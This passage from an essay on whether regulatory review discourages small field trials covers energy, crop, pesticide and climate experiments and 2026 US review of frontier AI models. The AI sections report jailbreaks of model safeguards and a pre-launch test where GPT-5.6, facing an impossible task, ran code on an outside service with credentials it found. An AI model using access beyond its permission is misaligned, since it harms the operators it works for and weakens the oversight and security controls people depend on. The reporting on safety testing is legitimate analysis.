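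There is better evidence that staff and shared studies help. For four years from the mid-2000s, a special fund increased the bureau's geothermal budget roughly threefold or more, and the bureau processed more drilling permits by a similar percentage. In 2008, a single study of geothermal leasing across the West removed the need for 295 separate assessments, according to OpenEI's *Geothermal Permitting and NEPA Timelines*. Like the Danish university units that helped academic researchers, these measures reduced each sponsor's share of the fixed cost without weakening the standard.

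### A short licence for tidal and wave devices

Tidal and wave power offer a more direct test, because the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission created a licence specifically for pilots. Companies normally need a licence from the commission to generate electricity from moving water, and a conventional one can take years to get and last for decades. In 2005 the commission told Verdant Power, a company testing turbines in New York's East River, that it could run a short experiment without a licence as long as the test did not feed or displace power on the grid, so in effect review was triggered by selling power rather than by installing a turbine.

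In 2008 the commission added a pilot licence for devices that did supply the grid, with conditions that come close to a legal definition of a reversible trial. A project had to be no larger than 5 megawatts, avoid sensitive places and be easy to shut down or remove. The company also had to monitor the effects closely and remove everything at the end unless it got a full licence. In exchange, the commission aimed to decide within about six months of receiving a complete application.

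At least four projects received one in the first dozen years.

| Project | Licence issued | Approximate wait after final application | What went into the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| East River, New York | January 2012 | 13 months | 3 turbines out of a permitted 30, in 2020 |
| Cobscook Bay, Maine | February 2012 | 6 months | 1 turbine, in 2012 |
| Admiralty Inlet, Washington | March 2014 | 2 years | Nothing |
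| Igiugig, Alaska | May 2019 | 6 months | 1 river turbine in 2019, and later a second |

The commission met its target in Maine and Alaska, yet few companies followed. This is evidence against the idea that the main licence was the obstacle to small trials. A company also had to pay for the turbine, the cable and the monitoring, and to satisfy several other agencies about fish, shipping and the seabed, so testing would have been expensive even if the licence had been free.

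The effects of review, opposition and cost are hard to separate in the Admiralty Inlet project. Native American tribes worried about fishing, and the owner of a nearby undersea telecommunications cable worried about damage to it. Their objections probably contributed to the two-year wait. The local utility eventually got its licence but gave up six months later because the cost had risen far beyond the original estimate and the Energy Department would not cover the increase.

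### Test sites that many companies share

Another way to deal with the fixed cost of environmental review is to do the shared work once for all projects. The European Marine Energy Centre (EMEC) opened in Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, in 2003. It provides berths with cables to the shore and has already done much of the environmental work for the site. Developers still need permission for their own devices, but they can rely on the centre's studies and years of wildlife observations.

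Public bodies put about £36 million into the centre in its early years, and companies have since tested more than 30 devices there. That is very roughly £1 million per device, much of it for cables and equipment that a developer would have needed anyway. Few start-ups could have raised that money for a single test at an unproven site.

PacWave, the American equivalent, took far longer. Oregon State University chose the waters off Newport, Oregon, in 2013 and got its federal licence in 2021, when it expected the site to cost about $80 million. The licence allows up to 20 wave devices at a time, in four berths about seven miles from shore. Eight years is a long time to get a licence, although the university was also raising money and designing the site. Companies that come later are covered by the same licence and mainly need to show that their machines fit its terms.

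In the two-step model, a shared site reduces *T* for every sponsor after the first. It also limits what a trial can show, because a device that survives off Newport may still fail in a different sea, and a fish study in one channel is weak evidence about another. Sharing a site works best when most of a reviewer's questions would be about the place rather than the product.

### The Energy Department's exclusion for pilots

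An Energy Department categorical exclusion explicitly covers small-scale research and small pilot projects, "generally less than 2 years", that researchers run to verify a concept. Any construction must be on or next to previously developed or disturbed land, with roads and power nearby. A separate exclusion covers small renewable energy tests in water.

The department expressly leaves demonstration projects out of the exclusion, defining them as projects large enough to show whether a technology would work at commercial scale. A company testing whether its idea works at all can therefore use the exclusion, while one testing whether the idea would be profitable needs an environmental assessment or a full impact statement unless another exclusion applies. This distinction is sensible as a rough guide to size, but companies could relabel their projects to qualify, since the same machine can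 be used to test both.

Much of the department's work qualifies for an exclusion, which helps explain its 96 percent figure in Zapatka and Landau's data. Those data cannot show how many of the pilots would have gone ahead under a full assessment. The exclusion applies only to NEPA, so a pilot may still need a state water permit or a local building permit.

### Crop trials, where somebody counted

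Field trials of genetically engineered crops provide the best outdoor evidence because there are yearly counts of them. In the late 1980s, a company needed a permit from the US Agriculture Department to grow such a crop outdoors, and getting one could take 120 days. In 1993 the department introduced a notification scheme for six common crops, including maize and soybeans. Under the scheme, a company certified that its trial met certain standards and could expect an answer within 30 days. The department extended the scheme to most other plants in 1997.

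Its figures for approved trials look at first like strong support for the claim.

| Year | Approved field trials | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 90 | 76% |
| 1992 | 160 | 78% |
| 1993 | 301 | 88% |
| 1994 | 579 | 92% |
| 1995 | 711 | 23% |

The number of trials more than tripled in the two years after 1992, and most soon went through the notification route. But it had already been growing by more than 75 percent a year under the permit system, and the growth rate rose only a little after the change before falling sharply. Companies were hurrying to sell the first engineered crops, which reached American farmers in the mid-1990s, and would have run many of these trials under permits too. The notification scheme probably helped the department keep up with demand, a real benefit but a smaller one than one might infer from the raw figures.

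The counts are also a weak measure because one approval can cover many fields and many genetic changes. The yearly number of approvals peaked at 1,194 in 2002 and later declined, while the number of sites and genetic changes they covered rose steeply, as companies bundled more into each approval. A critic who looked only at approvals would have concluded that research was shrinking when it was growing.

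From 2021 the department required permits again, until a court struck down the new rules in December 2024. This period is hard to use as a reverse test because the same rules exempted many gene-edited plants from regulation. A fall in approvals could mean fewer trials, or only that more trials needed no approval.

Europe is a weak test of how stricter rules affect trials, because most of the collapse in trials there came before the rules applied. A directive that the EU adopted in 2001 and applied from October 2002 required fuller risk assessments from sponsors and gave the public a larger role. A survey for the European Commission found that applications had already fallen by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001.

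During those years European governments stopped approving new engineered crops for sale, supermarkets promised not to stock them, and activists tore up trial plots. A field trial is worth little to a company that doubts it will be allowed to sell the crop or find a buyer for it. Some companies may also have been anticipating the directive, which the Commission had proposed in 1998, but the blocked launches and the public hostility behind them probably reduced trials much more than the trial rules did. By the mid-2010s applications in the EU had fallen to about a dozen a year.

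Bernauer and colleagues (2011) separated the cost of regulation from the cost of public opposition for a set of engineered wheat trials in Switzerland. For every euro spent on the research, the trials needed another 78 cents for security against vandals, 31 cents for biosafety measures and 17 cents for government supervision. Public opposition therefore cost more than regulation, even if all of the biosafety spending counts as regulation. The two costs aren't fully separate, because review can help opponents find a trial. European rules, for example, required governments to publish trial locations. Switzerland later set up a guarded site where several research groups could run trials behind one fence, similar to the shared test sites for wave and tidal devices at the European Marine Energy Centre (EMEC).

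In April 2022, England made trials easier for gene-edited plants, but only those with changes that traditional breeding could also have produced. Researchers now notify the government instead of applying for consent, which took up to 90 days and cost about £5,000 in fees. They submitted a handful of notices in the first year. That could be a large proportional increase, because England had been receiving very few applications, but the numbers are too small to prove much. Parliament was also preparing a law to let companies sell these plants, which companies could use from November 2025. As with the American scheme of 1993, the prospect of commercial sale and the easier trial process arrived close together.

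### Ten acres of pesticide and a plot of strawberries

In the United States, a company can generally test an unregistered pesticide without an experimental permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if the tests cover no more than 10 acres of land in total for each pest, or one acre of water. The company must not expect any benefit from the pest control itself. It must also destroy any food from the plot, or feed it only to laboratory animals, unless the EPA has already set a safe residue limit for that crop.

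This rule removes the fixed approval cost from small trials more completely than any of the energy exclusions, because the sponsor does not have to ask anyone whether a trial qualifies. The limit applies to total acreage, so a company cannot exempt twenty nine-acre trials by counting each one separately. Sponsors do not have to report trials below the limit, however, so there is no count of how many take place, or of how many companies stop at 9.9 acres when a 15-acre trial would have taught them more.

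Acreage is a poor measure of risk if the thing being tested can multiply and spread. In 1983 scientists at the University of California got federal approval to spray a plot of potatoes with bacteria engineered to protect plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and others sued, and the courts stopped the test because the government had not properly studied its environmental effects under NEPA. The company Advanced Genetic Sciences planned a similar test on a small plot of strawberries. While it waited, it injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland building without permission, and the EPA fined it for doing so.

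Both tests went ahead in April 1987. Vandals pulled up many of the strawberry plants beforehand, but the company replanted them and continued with little delay. Review and litigation had delayed a tiny trial by about four years. The rooftop episode is the closest case in environmental history to the behaviour that the fixed-cost claim predicts, although the company avoided review by running a smaller, secret trial rather than by going to launch. The EPA now requires notice before even a small outdoor test of many engineered microbes.

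### Two outdoor climate experiments

On April 2, 2024, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying a fine mist of sea salt from the deck of the *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier and museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to know how the particles behave in outdoor air. Salt particles of the right size might one day whiten clouds over the ocean, which would then reflect more sunlight and cool the planet. The test was far too small to affect the weather.

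City officials had not known about the experiment in advance, and in May they told the researchers to stop, saying it violated the ship's lease. The city then hired consultants, who found no measurable health risk to the neighbourhood. In June the council voted unanimously against letting the test resume.

No prior scientific or environmental review had delayed this trial or made it larger. The only examination of its safety came after it had started, and was favourable. A political decision made the trial impossible at that site, and the council members objected mainly to the lack of notice and of any clear benefit to the city. An earlier review might have given the researchers a permit to point to, or it might have brought the same refusal before the trial began. E&E News reported in 2025 that the team had hoped to go on to a test over thousands of square miles of ocean, which makes the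 council's suspicion easier to understand, even though the trial on the *Hornet* was harmless.

The other experiment went through a full permit process. Scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts wanted to pour sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali, into the sea and measure how much more carbon dioxide the water absorbed from the air. Putting material into the ocean from a ship requires an EPA permit, even for research. The team initially proposed releasing about 6,600 gallons in 2024 and up to ten times as much a year later.

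The EPA asked for public comments, and fishing groups and some environmental organisations objected. The first step was delayed, at least partly because the ship the team needed was not available. In April 2025 the agency permitted a single release in the Gulf of Maine. That August the team released roughly 16,500 gallons, along with a red dye to track the water.

The trial was thus larger than the planned first step, a quarter the size of the second, and about a year late. The revised plan replaced the staged release with one medium-sized test, giving up the smaller release that would have served as a check on the larger one. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the permit process and how much to the ship. The EPA allowed the trial on conditions that included monitoring and stopping if the chemistry or the wildlife at the site looked wrong.

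The two cases differ in too many ways to show that a permit protects a trial from its opponents. The Gulf of Maine site was tens of miles out to sea, with no city council nearby to vote on the experiment. But its opponents could read about it and submit objections more than a year before the ship sailed, whereas many people in Alameda first learned of the experiment there from a newspaper, after the spraying had begun.

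## What government review did to frontier model releases in 2026

The scientists who wanted to release alkali into the Gulf of Maine could look up which permit they needed, but in the summer of 2026 the makers of the most capable AI models faced a review that the US government was still designing. It had no application form or published standard, and a White House official denied that developers needed permission. OpenAI still held back a finished model while officials tested it, so in practice the review came before deployment.

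| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws | About 50 partner organisations |
| May | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made testing agreements with AI developers | – |
| June 2 | President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
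| June 12 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| June 26 | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies |
| July 9 | OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 | The public |
| August | The administration finished its review framework and kept it private | – |
| November | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | – |

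### Mythos before the order

No rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The company warned that the model might be used in cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Willison, who had doubted that browser agents should be released at all, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

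The partners scanned their own code with the model and found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in about two months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found flaws more easily than they could check and patch them, so in the next stage of the release Anthropic began to shift its help towards patching. It also added about 150 organisations, many from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

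It was much less useful as a trial of how the public would behave. Anthropic chose partners whose software attackers could use to do the most damage, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Such organisations have strong reasons to use the model carefully, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how others would behave. The main aim was to give defenders a head start, which is the situation that *The Oracle's Gambit* models.

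Even so, Anthropic had released its most dangerous model in stages two months before the order. Other developers might have done the same that summer without government pressure.

### When the 30 days begin

Order 14409 gave federal agencies until August 1 to produce a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

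The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places the 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Developers and officials then choose the rest together. The wait can therefore come before a small trial, and it is a fixed approval cost in that it is no shorter for a preview with 20 companies than for one with 2,000.

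Whether it discourages trials depends on what happens before the wider launch, and the order does not specify that. The invented company's choice in the two-step model would change as follows.

| When the government gets its time | Expected cost of direct launch | Expected cost of trial first | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first outside release of any kind | $7.0m | $4.8m | Trial, by $2.2m |
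| The same, plus 14 days between trial and launch | $7.0m | $6.1m | Trial, by $0.9m |
| The same, plus 30 days between trial and launch | $7.0m | $7.6m | Direct launch, by $0.6m |
| 30 days before a release to partners only | $4.0m | $4.8m | Direct launch, by $0.8m |

The drafters probably had the first row in mind. There, the company waits once whether it runs a trial first or launches directly, so a trial is as attractive as it would be without review. If a second check took more than about 23 days, a direct launch would become the better choice.

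The last row follows the wording most literally. A developer that released to the public without first releasing to partners would never reach the event that the order mentions. Officials would be unlikely to welcome that, and companies have reasons to stay on good terms with them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers who don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Still, it is odd that a security measure's only stated wait applies to the more cautious kind of release.

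Order 14409 does not affect most AI trials. A start-up with an ordinary chatbot is far below the threshold, and a developer can try a covered model on its own employees without starting the 30-day window. The government gets access to a covered model but does not decide whether the developer may proceed. A device trial counts as approved if the FDA does not respond by the deadline. The order has no such rule, so a developer cannot cite the end of the window as proof that it may proceed. The order also does not specify whether an updated model needs a new window. If one is required, developers would have the usual reason to save up changes and submit them together.

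### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The most drastic intervention of the summer affected models that had already launched. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for all customers.

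Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government may have had stronger evidence than it gave the company.

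Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private specialists, but this cooperation did not protect it afterwards. In the two-step model, the threat of a forced withdrawal raises *L*, the cost of a bad launch, which normally strengthens the case for a trial. But a trial only helps if it can reveal the problem. Five hundred ordinary users would be unlikely to find a jailbreak, and if they did, the company still would not know how officials would judge it. A developer that fears a forced withdrawal would do better to hire more specialists to attack its safeguards, or to spend more time talking to the Commerce Department.

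The directive also restricted small trials as much as launches, because a single foreign participant was enough to violate it. Anthropic was offering a Fable model to the public again by November.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty companies

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI sent the government names of customers and got feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The preview began with about 20 companies on June 26.

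CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, news broke that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI launched the model two days later. The White House disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," an official says in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence from 2026 against the claim that review leads to direct launches, because review turned a planned open launch into a staged one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that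 officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

However, the open launch would not have been a direct launch, because OpenAI already ran its own field trials. Before it released the previous model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. GPT-5.6 had early testers too. When it came out, the head of one software company wrote that he had been using it "for months". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, another executive mentioned that he had lost access at some point but did not explain why.

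The government's request therefore seems to have added a second, smaller trial after the first. If the request also caused some early testers to lose access, it cut the first trial short. Either way, the number of limited releases rose by one, but the share of launches preceded by a field trial stayed the same.

OpenAI also had little choice. Two weeks earlier, it had seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. Like the drug law of 1962, the request in effect ruled out a direct launch, so this case is not evidence of what a developer would do if a trial were merely expensive.

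### What the previews measured

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a sensible reason for the preview. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had much stricter safeguards than its predecessors, and OpenAI wanted to know whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. A small trial can answer that question well, because if the safeguards wrongly block one task in twenty, 20 companies will notice on the first day. But the preview was nearly useless for detecting rare harms. Even if none of the 20 companies had a serious problem, the true rate could still have been as high as 14 percent of companies.

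OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the safeguards hindered the partners. Some of the most useful safety evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, comes from other sources.

One was a simulation in which OpenAI took past GPT-5.5 conversations from ChatGPT users who allow such use of their data and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each. An automated system then looked for answers that broke the rules. The simulation forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates.

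If 0.02 percent of a model's answers are bad, a company needs about 15,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and far more to compare two models. An easy way to get that many answers is to replay old conversations. This resembles a shadow deployment, except that the conversations are stored rather than live. It exposes no new outside user to the model, so the order's 30 days would not apply. But replay tests only the last answer in each conversation. It cannot show how people would have reacted, which is what OpenAI most needed to know about the flattering model of April 2025.

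OpenAI also gave four private testing organisations access from June 3. They had 36 days before the launch on July 9, compared with 23 if OpenAI had launched on June 26. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found, so the delay may have made the product safer even if the 20 companies reported nothing of interest. But these testers were hired to attack the product, and OpenAI could have given them the same 36 days without a preview.

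AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported and launched the model, although AISI expected to find more.

In June, the government had apparently forced Fable off the market over a single narrow jailbreak. The comparison is not quite fair, because AISI's testers, unlike a real attacker, could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system. The government may also have had undisclosed information about Fable. But it is hard to think of one published standard that would have produced both decisions.

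Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" after talking with the administration, but he didn't say what they were or whether they came from the partners, CAISI or the hired testers. When Sol's safeguards block a request, users can now easily retry it on a weaker model. That looks like the kind of fix a preview would suggest, though OpenAI presents it as part of a cautious start.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

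The administration finished the framework in early August and discussed it with industry in private meetings. Companies that weren't invited did not learn what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it, and on October 13, the date of Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner's list of what outsiders did not know included which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. If they may not, American review could displace the British testing that found many holes in GPT-5.6's safeguards.

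The cyber test itself should arguably stay secret, since attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The case for secrecy seems weaker for the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners. A sponsor that does not know how long a review will take, or what would count as passing, has to plan for the worst. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that publishing such details can speed up reviews considerably.

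Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened. But early access to a much better model is valuable, and a company left off the list has no clear way to appeal. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

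### An FDA for AI

Some people in the industry want a formal regime instead. In June, Amodei compared frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and suggested a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own research. Anthropic objected to the withdrawal of Fable, arguing that the government should have the power to block a model, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

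The case for mandatory review is that most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack are not the developer's customers and may never receive compensation from it, so the developer leaves out much of the harm when it weighs the risks. A field trial would not reveal the danger either, because few criminals would take part. Outside specialists can find weaknesses that the developer misses. AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, although OpenAI was using more than 700,000 hours of processor time to run automated attacks against them. But OpenAI gave AISI access voluntarily, and a less cooperative developer could have refused.

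Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. The GPT-5.6 review had something close to a licence but, as far as outsiders can tell, few required experiments.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly in several ways. Developers keep changing a model's training, instructions and safeguards, while a drug's molecule stays fixed, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. Nobody can yet list the possible harms, let alone estimate their rates. AI can also harm people who never used it, while most side effects of a drug affect only the patient. Other companies adapt models and build products on them, so the firm that applies for approval may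 not control what reaches the public.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is hopeless. Drug approval gives companies a reason to produce evidence they otherwise wouldn't, as the coronary stent trials also showed. They think governments could learn from lighter kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests before relying on approval. This seems right for rare harms, where a required trial with 500 users would be mostly a formality. It is less convincing for something like emotional dependence, which researchers already know how to measure in a small trial.

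Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and writers at the libertarian Cato Institute oppose requiring developers to ask for permission, arguing that delay keeps useful products from people and that large incumbents can bear the cost of approval more easily than newcomers. The GPT-5.6 episode partly supports their argument. OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington, and its chief executive discussed the model with the commerce secretary in person. A start-up with thirty employees would have struggled to do either. OpenAI also complained that the process kept its best tools from the people who defend computer systems.

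The 13-day delay was much shorter than the drug lag, though, which lasted years for some medicines. The few companies that can train a covered model today can also afford a review. The advantage to incumbents may be greater among customers than among developers, because the first 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 while their competitors waited. Incumbent developers could also gain an advantage if the threshold stays the same and training a model that strong becomes cheap.

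Two Republican congressmen proposed a bill in July that would address part of this by tying a developer's obligations to its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has proposed that developers report on risks at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. Duties like these apply mostly to the company rather than to each model, so one more small trial would add little to their cost.

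### Longer use inside the company

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has pointed out that barriers to release lengthen the time a model is used only inside the company that made it. A developer can use a finished model for its own research the same day. If it then waits a month to release the model, its researchers have a better tool than anyone else for that month, and they can use it to build the next model. This widens the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about, and outside researchers start looking for problems a month later.

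A model kept inside the company can still cause harm. Faced with an impossible task in one of AISI's pre-launch tests, GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service using credentials it had found or been given. This set off a security alert, though the credentials were not sensitive. A model with wider access to its developer's systems could do more damage, and a review that starts with the first outside user would come too late to prevent it.

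For GPT-5.6, the additional delay was small compared with the months for which some people had already been using the model. The preview also reduced the effect of the delay by giving 20 companies access. But under Order 14409, the full 30 days would come before any such preview. The government would have the model during that time, which is some protection, but the customers and researchers most likely to notice ordinary faults would not yet have access.

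Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a waiting period for internal use instead. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

Amodei's wait would keep a model out of the company's own research, while the May draft of the executive order would have kept it from outside users for up to 90 days. The two could therefore have almost opposite effects on field trials. If Amodei's wait covered only internal research, the company could run a field trial with outside users during that time without adding any delay, and it would have the results before the model began work on its successor.

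Enforcement would be harder because outsiders can see whether a company has launched a product but not which model its researchers are using. Developers would also have a strong motive to cheat, because a company that believes its new model can speed up its research may lose more from three months without it than from a late launch.

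## Permits and compliance costs for AI in software, cars and clinics

Most AI developers will never train a model powerful enough to fall under the American frontier reviews. They make phone apps, hiring software, self-driving cars or programs that read X-rays, and they deal with privacy regulators, state motor vehicle departments and the FDA. Some of these regulators' rules are old enough that researchers have counted what companies did under them, but they have seldom counted field trials.

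### Apps after the European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, does not require developers to get permission before releasing an app. But anyone who handles Europeans' personal data has to let users see and delete it, and may need a lawyer and a data protection officer. Much of that is a fixed cost that a developer pays once, with or without a trial before release, so it could lead the developer to abandon an app but not to skip a trial.

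In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. No complete catalogue existed, so they started from a partial list and kept adding the "similar apps" that Google suggested. New apps often entered their data some months after release, which would have made the last few quarters appear to have fewer new apps than they did. To correct for this, they compared apps from different quarters at the same age.

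The number of new apps fell by 47 percent after the law. About 600,000 apps left the store in the quarter when the law took effect, compared with the usual 100,000. In a 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

Whether the missing apps matter depends on how well developers can predict success. If they predict it perfectly, a higher fixed cost stops only the apps that would have failed, so people lose almost nothing. If they can't predict it at all, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of successful ones.

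| Measure, for apps released after the law | Change |
|---|---|
| New apps | −47% |
| Apps that reached 10,000 installations | −44% |
| Apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40% |
| Use of the new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45% |

The number of hit apps fell only slightly less than the total number of apps, so developers had little ability to predict which apps would succeed. Managers at Bing were similarly bad at guessing which of their ideas would work. A fixed cost eliminates the products whose makers expect the least from them, but those expectations are poor predictors of success. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

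The privacy law may not have caused the decline. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attribute it to Google, which was removing old, copied and non-compliant apps at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, and about half a million more by the end of April, weeks before the law applied. The one-day drop looks more like a mass deletion than thousands of separate decisions by developers. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed that spring.

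The study also had no unaffected comparison group. In the year after the law, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps by developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues think the law's influence reached those countries too, but the figures fit the critics' explanation at least as well.

The fall in new apps is better evidence than the exits, because it also happened in Apple's store, where the number of new apps roughly halved by late 2018. Google's purge can't explain that. But in 2017 Apple had begun rejecting apps built from templates, and new releases on both stores were already falling before the law applied. The law probably stopped many apps, though perhaps far fewer than half.

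The study suggests that the products a fixed cost eliminates would have been nearly as useful as the ones that survive. However, none of these apps was a field trial, because anyone could download them.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products came to the EU months after their first release elsewhere.

| Product | First public release | EU release | Approximate gap |
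|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so they cannot have directly caused these delays. Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about Bard, and later asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed a competition law that requires it to open some features to rivals. Britain kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, yet Bard and Claude were available there from the start, so the text of that law does not fully explain the delays.

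The table lists delays that people noticed. It leaves out products released everywhere on the same day, so it can't show how common delays are. It also doesn't show how many trials companies ran or abandoned in Europe.

A rule that delays a product's launch in one region can make that launch better tested, but people elsewhere bear the risk of using the product first. In the practolol case, American regulators could watch what happened to British patients. A late AI release can give European users a similar advantage. Americans had been using Meta AI for a year and a half by the time it reached the EU, where Meta started with a text-only version.

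### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside the category. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and provide for human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the maker checks its own compliance and can launch without an authority's approval.

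A trial of the same system does need permission. The act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can try its hiring software on old applications without telling anyone, but not on current applicants.

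Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs trials outside a sandbox (a scheme in which an authority supervises a company's tests). The company must submit a plan for approval to the national authority that polices AI products. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

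That last condition comes close to requiring that the trial be reversible. It is easier to meet for a credit score that a bank employee can overrule than for hiring, because a wrongly rejected applicant can't have the job once someone else has started it.

In the two-step model, a 30-day wait before the trial alone made a direct launch $0.8 million cheaper. Complying with the high-risk rules adds to the cost of a launch, but that cost would have to exceed $13 million to change the invented company's choice. The company could instead make the trial worthwhile by doing useful work for a little over a week of the 30 days.

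Changes to the timetable have made the imbalance worse for now. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted them in July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
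| Every member state must have a sandbox | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

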